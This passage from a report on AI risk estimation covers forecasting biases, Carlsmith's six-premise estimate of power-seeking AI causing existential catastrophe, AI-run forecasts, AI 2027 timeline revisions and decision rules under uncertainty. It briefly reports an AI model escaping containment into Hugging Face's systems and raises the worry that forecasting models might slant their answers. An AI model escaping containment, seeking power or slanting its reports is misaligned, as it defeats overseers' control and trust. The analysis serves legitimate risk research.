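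The survey also contradicts SaferAI's experience that experts agree more on narrow questions. The groups roughly agreed on the size of the risk, but respondents disagreed about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. Some of the agreement on the modelled totals arose because the researchers supplied the same range of damage for everyone. The narrow questions were useful because they revealed a disagreement that the totals did not show. If states are the main danger, for instance, restricting public access to an AI model will do little, because states can probably get around the restrictions.

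The two biology estimates are only loosely comparable, because the direct estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey (0.3% a year) covers more kinds of epidemic than the estimate from Righetti's model (0.15%). No outcomes are available, for biology or for the worm study, to show which method was more accurate.

### Convincing stories and missing branches

People can also misjudge a scenario because of how the analyst presents it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations.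 The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second.

The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. People asked directly for the probability of a detailed AI scenario could overestimate it in the same way, since a good scenario supplies many reasons for the events in it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps prevents this particular error, because the product can't be higher than any one of them.

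A tree has the opposite weakness of leaving out whatever its author didn't think of. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a diagram of reasons a car won't start. The full tree had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures in each branch.

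People who saw the full tree put 8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism together. Other participants saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and gave most of the missing 39% to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

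Reviewers may miss gaps in an AI risk model. A mechanic knows from daily work that ignition systems fail, but nobody has comparable experience of attacks that use future AI.

Dividing a branch can also make it seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of about 92%. But dividing unnatural causes raised that estimate from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of 8%.

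An analyst can raise or lower an estimate without adding any evidence. Listing more routes to the same harm tends to raise the total, while dividing one route into more steps tends to lower it if experts are reluctant to call a step almost certain.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known dispute about the second effect concerns a much larger risk. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, by 2070. In the first version, from 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

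| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 13.5% |
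| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The standard objection to such calculations is that they commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the result. They also forget to update as they go along, although the fifth premise is more likely if the first four have come true. And they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

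Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown strength that the forecaster doubted at the start, which should raise the estimate for the sixth. With an 80% chance at each stage, the result would have been 26%. Moderate changes at each stage can therefore change the result greatly, although Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong.

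Carlsmith's result is just as sensitive. Increasing the first five probabilities by a fifth, so that 40% becomes 48% and 65% becomes 78%, raises the total from 5.1% to 12.8%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 48% for questions like these. The number of premises also depends partly on how the argument is presented. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument with somewhat different claims and lists AI systems' awareness of their own situation separately.

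Carlsmith acknowledged that the result might depend too much on the number of premises, and tried to keep the probabilities consistent with other judgements about the same subject. He also described estimates based on the premises as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quotes him as willing to add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. The commenter also noted that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, and thought this was "an awful lot of confidence".

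A long chain of premises doesn't have to give a low probability. One reviewer of the draft used the same six premises and arrived at 30% by giving every premise after the first a probability of at least 75%. The objection identifies a possible error, but Carlsmith's later increase doesn't show that his first calculation was biased, because new evidence about AI could also have caused the increase.

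One way to check an estimate built from steps is to merge some of the premises. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises have a combined probability of 10.4%. Someone who accepts his numbers could ask directly how likely humanity is to permanently lose power to such systems if companies can build them and have strong reasons to. If their answer is 25%, the overall estimate becomes 12.4%, and they have to decide whether they underestimated the separate premises or overestimated the merged one.

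### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking the question both ways has some experimental support. When Gomez and colleagues repeated the direct question at the end, most participants kept their original answer, but those who changed it became more accurate. Their average Brier score improved by 0.05. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The study had no group that answered twice without considering the parts in between, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

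This suggests using the steps to inform a final judgement instead of taking the formula's result as the estimate. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this design with AI forecasters. One AI agent breaks a question into up to five smaller ones, and others answer them without knowing the main question. The first agent then sees their answers and forecasts the main question directly. A forecaster working this way can allow for a consideration that none of the smaller questions covered, as Fabien wanted, and the separate answers can still be inspected. But the forecaster can also ignore inconvenient answers, so an analyst should publish the figure calculated from the steps beside the final one and explain any difference.

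Jackson and colleagues propose going further by building several models with different structures. Similar results would give the analyst more reason for confidence, and if the results differ, the analyst can look for the assumption responsible. The models might also identify the same countermeasure as best while giving different estimates of the damage. The argument is sensible and comes partly from weather forecasting, but it hasn't had a comparable test for AI risk. Models that rely on the same experts may also give similar results because they contain the same mistakes.

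The wording of a question can reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, this fell to 25%. Analysts can easily ask for counts of events that happen often, such as attempted frauds, but it is harder to picture 100 versions of a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

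Adding an "other" branch offers limited protection against omissions. The car diagram had one, but people assigned far too little probability to it, and asking them to think about what the tree had left out only partly helped. An analyst would do better to estimate the branch separately, for instance by checking how many recent incidents followed a route that an older model had omitted. That estimate wouldn't depend on how complete the tree appears.

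Adding specific alternative paths guards better against omissions, because people give weight to a branch once they see it. But they may give it too much, as they did with unnatural deaths. If a second team groups the same routes under different headings and gets a very different total, at least part of the difference comes from the headings.

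## Checking and revising the estimates as AI changes

An estimate of AI risk can need revising because a more capable model appears, someone finds that a number was wrong, or harm occurs in a way that none of the scenarios included. These revisions take very different amounts of work.

When a more capable model appears, the analyst usually needs only its benchmark score to update the estimate. Suppose the hardest Cybench task the model can solve took the fastest human team 244 minutes. The experts in the March 2025 pilot estimated on average that a criminal group using such a model would have a 48% chance of completing the step, so the analyst enters 48% and runs the simulation again. The analyst doesn't have to consult the experts again until models saturate the benchmark.

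Correcting a wrong number changes the curve itself. The ransomware model for small firms assumes that, without AI, 30% of victims pay the ransom, and ransoms make up about a fifth of the $815,000 cost of a successful attack. If insurers' records showed that only 20% pay, the baseline cost would fall by about 7%, to $761,000. The experts would also have to reconsider their estimates of victims' payments with AI, because they saw the old baseline when making them. The steps of the attack would stay the same.

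Sometimes a scenario's steps no longer describe what happens. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). This incident doesn't fit SaferAI's grid of attackers, targets and attacks, because every attacker on it is a human group. Raising the number of criminals or their chance of success wouldn't account for it. An analyst would need a new scenario that starts with the number of AI agents at work, and would then estimate how often an agent tries to get around its restrictions, how often the containment fails, and how much damage the agent does before someone stops it. The analyst could keep some parts of the old models, such as the cost of a break-in.

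The incident shows that the path exists but is weak evidence of how often anyone will take it. Under the same assumptions as the 3/n rule, a single event in one year is compatible with any rate from about one every 20 years to nearly five a year.

### What a year of incidents can test

Murray and colleagues argue that a risk model is easier to refute when it uses numbers instead of words such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures hardly change, the modelers should review it. How well one year of data can test a model depends on the size of the change it predicts.

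Suppose there were four incidents a year before criminals had capable AI, and six in the year after. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing exactly *n* in a year is

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

| True change in the rate | Expected incidents | Chance of exactly six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10.4% |
| Twofold rise | 8 | 12.2% |
| Tenfold rise | 40 | about 2 in 100 billion |

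Six incidents nearly rule out the tenfold rise. The probability of seeing six is 12.2% if the rate doubled and 10.4% if it didn't change, so they favour a twofold rise over no change by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who had thought these two equally likely should now give the twofold rise a probability of 54%, which is little to learn from a year of waiting. Two years with eight incidents each would favour the twofold rise by 22 to 1, but by then criminals would be using different AI.

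Counts of frequent crimes are much larger, so chance affects them less. It still affects them more than the formula implies, because incidents cluster when one group attacks many firms through the same weakness.

Counting more incidents doesn't correct errors in how they are counted, and several kinds of error could make a doubling of attacks show up as the same six incidents. Suppose victims used to report half of all attacks, so four reports meant eight attacks. If attacks double to 16 but victims now report only three in eight, there will again be six reports. Under-reporting at a constant rate wouldn't affect the ratio of new reports to old, but reporting habits change. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also worried that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did. Public databases of software weaknesses typically don't record whether AI played a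 part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

Better defences have a similar effect. If successful attacks would have doubled from 4 to 8 but companies now stop a quarter of them, the count is 6. SaferAI's cyber models leave out new defences, so they predict what would happen without them, which nobody can observe. A correct estimate of how much AI helps attackers would therefore look too high when compared with the actual count.

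AI can also improve partway through the measurement. If the rate is four a year until a new model comes out at the start of July and eight a year afterwards, the expected total for the year is 2 + 4 = 6, which matches neither model's annual rate. Murray and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with using such data. They advise anyone who tries to use it to record the best open and the best closed AI models at each date, since criminals may use them in different ways.

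The baseline for measuring uplift, attacks carried out without AI, is also disappearing as criminals make AI part of their ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only in experiments with recruited participants.

### Checking one part at a time

Such experiments can test a single part of a model, particularly if the analysts publish their predictions first. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before uplift studies in cybersecurity, and expect this to be the least noisy check available. The forecasts of a large benefit from AI were on record before the laboratory trial with novices, so the forecasters couldn't claim afterwards to have expected the trial to find none. An uplift study tests how much AI helps people who have agreed to attempt a task, but it can't show how many criminals would attempt it.

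Security companies, and large firms that face constant attacks, have data on real criminals and may notice if one stage of an attack starts to succeed more often. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine encryption with data theft once AI saturates BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for these companies to see. The prediction is useful because companies know which attacks to watch for. But the methodology paper gives no figure for the rise, and a prediction of a "substantial" rise is hard to refute.

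The easiest check is to have a specialist review the estimates. In one test, researchers falsified three of twelve estimates, changing one step's probability from 50% to 85%, another from 70% to 90%, and a third from 90% to 25%. A cybersecurity reviewer objected to all three, though the researchers had warned him that some estimates might be false. Uncorrected, the changes would have lowered the attack's estimated chance of success by about 39%.

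The reviewer's comments were milder than "spotted all three" suggests. He called the first two "a little high" and proposed 60% for the first, which is closer to the original than to the false figure. He rejected the 25% more firmly, writing that the step wouldn't be much of an obstacle. The published log omits his comments on the nine genuine estimates, so readers can't tell how often he objected to those. The result is encouraging about whether reviewers can catch gross errors, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch a wrong number without being warned.

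Analysts can also test a model without outside data by varying one input at a time to see whether the total or the ranking of the factors changes. An error in a factor matters less if that factor hardly affects the total, but a model whose results stay stable under this test can still be wrong.

Jackson and colleagues regard a log of assumptions as more practical than full validation. For each number, the analyst records the assumptions behind it, the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it. The entry for the ransomware payment rate, for instance, would name the survey behind the 30%. When a new survey appears, whoever maintains the model can find every number that depends on the old survey.

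Workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update the estimates. They generally preferred to update in response to events, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption, rather than only on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule wastes work when little has changed and is too slow when AI is changing quickly. However, someone has to watch for these events, and some of the evidence is in AI companies' records of how customers use their models, which outsiders seldom see. Participants also doubted that risk modellers had the resources to keep up.

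### Weekly forecasts by AI models

One response to the shortage of people is to have AI models update the estimates, as the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) does for catastrophic risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses four of the highest-scoring models on an index of general AI capability. The first group, in September 2026, was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, and the dashboard shows the median.

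A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The table sets the first published forecasts beside the answers that human experts gave to similar questions in May and June 2026:

| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI, experts | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
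| Any cause, experts | | | 4.2% | 10% |

The AI models gave higher risk estimates than the experts, and the gap is widest for the distant future. The models' estimates also differ from each other. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median of the four models' estimates implies that the other two each gave at least 4.5%.

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. Each model forecasts the best score on the capability index six months ahead, then estimates the risks again for higher and lower scores. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Multiplying the headline figure by this factor gives about 0.67%. The increase is a forecast of what would accompany faster progress and does not measure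 the effect of that progress.

In AIRO, models estimate the overall probability directly, without a causal scenario. This makes the estimate quick to update, but when it changes, the models' short rationales are the only evidence of why.

The main reason to take the models' forecasts seriously is their record on ordinary questions. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, covers topics such as economic data and includes questions from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

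Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and hardly updating them, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspected that some AI systems mostly copy market prices, because an older model, GPT-4.5, had almost perfectly matched the prices it was shown.

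Dominus (2026) tested this by comparing the forecasts of ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had been given. As of August 2026, none of the 527 entrants had beaten the price, after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the human superforecasters' median forecast came closest.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human. So even if the comparison on ForecastBench was unfair, the best AI teams are about as good as the best human teams on short-term questions.

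### Why the record says less about rare events

Questions that resolve within months provide little evidence about the accuracy of probability forecasts as low as one in 200. If no AI-caused catastrophe happens by 2050, that will only slightly favour the experts' 2% forecast over AIRO's 6%, with a likelihood ratio of 0.98 to 0.94, or about 1.04 to 1. AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms, such as cyber incidents, will provide a test sooner.

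*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score forecasts of rare events without waiting for real-world outcomes. The researchers ran a city-building game to a certain point, described the city to 24 AI models, and asked them to estimate the chance of events such as disasters in the city's next few years. They then replayed the game 1,000 times from that point to measure how often each event happened.

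On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a constant forecast of 5%.

This probably overstates the bias. The researchers selected the questions after learning that the events were rare, and on a set chosen that way, even a sensible forecaster who is unsure of the odds will give estimates that look too high. The constant answer of 5% also benefits from knowledge of how the set was chosen. The models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed and couldn't look anything up, unlike AIRO's models. This evidence doesn't justify dividing AIRO's figures by ten.

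Forecasts of how bad things could get have been both too low and too high, and no single correction would fix both errors. In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked models for a value that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded that value 56% of the time, so the models had underestimated growth. They made the same mistake with historical measles data. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes the opposite error in more capable models, which put too much weight on continued growth and set their high-end forecasts too high for the common cases where growth levels off. Scoring at the usual cut-offs misses this error.

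Jackson and colleagues raise a further concern, specific to AI risk. The forecasting models are built in much the same way as the systems they assess, and more capable models might eventually slant their answers. Agreement with human experts is not an independent check either, because AIRO's models can read the experts' published forecasts.

### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

One advantage of capability forecasts is that events can contradict them within months. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its detailed scenario, AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Unlike most planners' scenarios, it came with numerical models for its dates.

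The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the models extrapolated AI's "time horizon", which is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many take

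T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10*T* months, whatever its starting value. If the first doubling takes five months, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. An AI that starts with a time horizon 1,000 times shorter, a gap of about ten doublings, would reach the same level only 11 months later, compared with 50 months later if every doubling took five months. The choice of curve largely determined the date, and titotal argued that there was little evidence for that choice.

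The group has since replaced the model and revised its dates several times. The table uses two of its milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so capable that the company would rather have AIs do its research alone than have the best human researchers do it without AI.

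| Date | Forecast or finding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| Start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Measured progress is at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
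| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The 65% comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the scenario because it contained so many specific predictions. Averaging by category gives about 65%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. With data up to July, they raised the category average to about 75%.

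The April revision combined new data with judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added test results for newer models, and Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the estimated date forward by about six months. No test can yet show whether one year or three is right.

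By August the forecasters themselves described "huge weaknesses" in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They also wrote that people strongly disagreed about how far growth would accelerate, which is close to titotal's objection. They began to use other evidence too, such as how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

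The November revision followed an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

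They concluded that their model had been wrong, but could not establish why. In the meantime, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. Those gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered figure deserves the least trust because it comes from the few simulations that happened to fit, and a model with a faulty structure can fit one observation for the wrong reason.

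The new evidence is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the low end, AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The forecasters first estimated 2027, then 2029, and now 2027 again. This supports the scenario's dates so far, but it doesn't validate the 2025 calculation, because the new forecast relies on evidence that didn't exist then and on methods the group adopted after finding fault with the old ones.

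## Making decisions when the probabilities are disputed

Governments and companies have to decide on safeguards while forecasters still disagree about the risk, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Some critics conclude that officials should ignore the estimates. Others look for policies that would make sense under most of them. For some decisions, a very rough estimate is enough.

### The case against numbers

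In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government must be able to justify its policies to the people those policies burden. It therefore shouldn't restrict, say, the open release of AI models because of a probability that nobody can explain. They see three ways to justify a probability and think none of them works for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

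One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. People have proposed comparing extinction by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. Analysts have no comparable theory for extrapolating from small AI accidents to the probability of extinction.

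That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from forecasters' past records who is right, because the usual scores barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common score and a trillion under another.

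Those figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and the questions cover events of every probability. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Researchers can generate that many questions from a simulation, as they did with the city-building game. But skill at forecasting disasters in a simulated city may not carry over to forecasting human extinction, so the lack of similar cases is the more serious problem.

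Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That argument is about who has to justify a policy, so anyone estimating the size of the risk still needs to consider bias in both directions.

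Their argument is much weaker against estimates of ordinary cybercrime, which has a record of past cases. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and don't object to companies using risk forecasts privately.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) makes a different complaint, about the fashion for quoting a personal "probability of doom". He wrote it after a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford argues that forecasting improved when people began to state a measurable outcome and a deadline and then check the result, which nobody can do after human extinction. He also thinks that people often make predictions to attract attention or build a reputation.

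His best example is a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped the company. A P(doom) of 10% has the same weakness, because an official can't use it to decide what to protect. This is partly an argument for writing a causal scenario, which does show what to protect, before asking for the probability.

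### The number hidden in a decision

The usual reply to such critics is that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose a certain harm would cost $10 billion, and experts put its annual probability anywhere between 0.00001 and 0.01. A safeguard would halve that probability for $5 million a year. If the probability is *p*, the safeguard saves on average

0.5 × *p* × $10 billion = *p* × $5 billion a year

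| Annual probability | Average saving per year | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | $50,000 | −$4.95 million |
| 0.0001 | $500,000 | −$4.5 million |
| 0.001 | $5 million | 0 |
| 0.01 | $50 million | $45 million |

The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.001. An official who rejects it because nobody knows the probability is acting as if the probability were below 0.001.

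This reply proves less than its supporters sometimes think, because the official may have other reasons to refuse, such as that the safeguard restricts people's freedom or that the money would do more good elsewhere. But it does apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that because the risk is uncertain, governments should also check that a policy helps if the risk is high.

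The calculation also makes the experts' task easier. Their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but for this decision they only need to settle whether the risk is above or below 0.001. A doctoral researcher made the same point in a comment on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, arguing that P(doom) matters only in relation to specific decisions, so the analyst should start by working out their thresholds.

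It is easier to show that a risk is above the threshold than below it. Suppose everyone agrees that at least two groups a year will attempt the attack and that at least one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The annual probability is then at least about 0.002, and the safeguard is worth buying whatever other routes exist. If an analyst instead calculates 0.0003 for the routes in the model, the total could still be above the threshold of 0.001, because the model may omit some routes.

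Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the question. Suppose an official considers every value between 0.00001 and 0.01 equally likely on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold step gets a third of the probability. The official would put the odds at two to one that the risk is below the line. But the average of all these values is 0.0014, because the highest values raise it so much. The safeguard therefore saves $7.2 million a year on average and is still worth its price.

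The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If the safeguard removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the probability has to be above 0.005, so a dispute about how well the safeguard works can matter as much as the dispute about the risk.

The method stops being useful for extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, the same $5 million safeguard pays for itself at a probability of one in eight billion. Nearly every published estimate is far above that, so almost any measure that might reduce the risk would be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

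### Bands and ranges

Experts who can't agree on a probability may still agree on its order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose among broad bands of likelihood and severity. An assessor can find the likelihood band by asking whether the event is more or less likely than 1 in 100, then 1 in 1,000, and so on, until they can't answer with confidence.

In the safeguard example, either a band from 0.001 to 0.01 or one from 0.0001 to 0.001 would be enough to decide. But if the break-even point were 0.0003, it would lie inside the lower band, and the assessors would have to be more precise. Combining bands also widens them. For example, a probability between 0.0001 and 0.001 and a cost between $1 billion and $10 billion give an expected harm between $100,000 and $10 million a year.

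Another option is to keep the experts' full range of probabilities and calculate the result at each end. If the same policy is better at both ends, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Here a different policy is better at each end, so the official needs a further rule. One is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse the chosen option could turn out than the best one. The largest possible regret is $4.95 million a year for buying the safeguard and $45 million a year for refusing it, so under this rule the official should buy it.

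The rule uses only the ends of the range, not the experts' views about which values are most likely. If the top of the range were 0.0015 instead of 0.01, the largest regret from refusing would be $2.5 million, and the rule would favour refusing. Experts would then argue about the highest plausible value, which may be no easier to settle, and anyone who wanted the safeguard could get it by proposing a higher value.

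### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists had a similar argument. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century but refused to say how likely each one was.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that fighting global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

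According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the authors thought probabilities would mislead because technology and society are reflexive, meaning that people respond to what they expect. Emissions depend on climate policy, which the forecast is supposed to inform. If a government reads that high emissions are likely and acts to prevent them, its response may make the forecast wrong.

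Advocates of probabilities answered that without them, decision-makers would make their own politically motivated guesses. Scientists did something similar. The scenarios had deliberately been published without probabilities, so two climate researchers who needed a probability distribution for future warming that same July treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely.

Neither side has won outright. The IPCC has generally continued to publish emissions scenarios without probabilities, but it gives probabilities for many physical findings. For sea-level rise, its latest assessment gives probabilities for the processes that scientists understand reasonably well and uses storylines to describe the possible rapid loss of ice sheets. Smith and Stern (2011) argue that a lack of probabilities rules out calculating expected benefit but doesn't prevent rational climate policy. EDHEC Climate Institute's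 *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) is an attempt to supply the probabilities that Schneider wanted.

AI analysts can divide their problem in much the same way. One question is how much damage criminals would do with a model of a stated ability. A broader question is whether companies will build such a model, which depends on laws, investment and the forecasts themselves. SaferAI's experts answer only the first question. A P(doom) estimate for 2100 covers both, and it is often unclear whether it assumes that governments will act.

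### Testing a policy over many futures

Three years after the dispute, Nakicenovic joined Robert Lempert and two other researchers in proposing an alternative. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call the usual approach "predict-then-act": experts agree on probabilities, and then analysts find the policy with the best average result. They recommend starting from the policies and looking for the conditions under which each would fail. One method for doing this is robust decision making:

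1. List the policies under consideration.
2. Use a computer model to generate thousands of plausible futures by varying the uncertain assumptions.
3. Calculate how each policy performs in each future.
4. Take a promising policy and separate the futures in which it does well from those in which it does badly.
5. Find the few assumptions that distinguish the bad cases.
6. Change the policy to protect against them, and test it again.
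7. Ask how likely the remaining bad cases would have to be to justify a different choice.

Probabilities come in only at the end, and only a few are needed. A small version with the safeguard shows how this works. Suppose a government could also spend $500,000 a year on monitoring and buy the safeguard only when a warning sign appears. These are the average yearly costs in millions of dollars, including the harm:

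| Future | No safeguard | Safeguard now | Monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (0.00001) | 0.1 | 5.05 | 0.6 |
| High risk (0.01), with a warning | 100 | 55 | 55.5 |
| High risk (0.01), without a warning | 100 | 55 | 100.5 |

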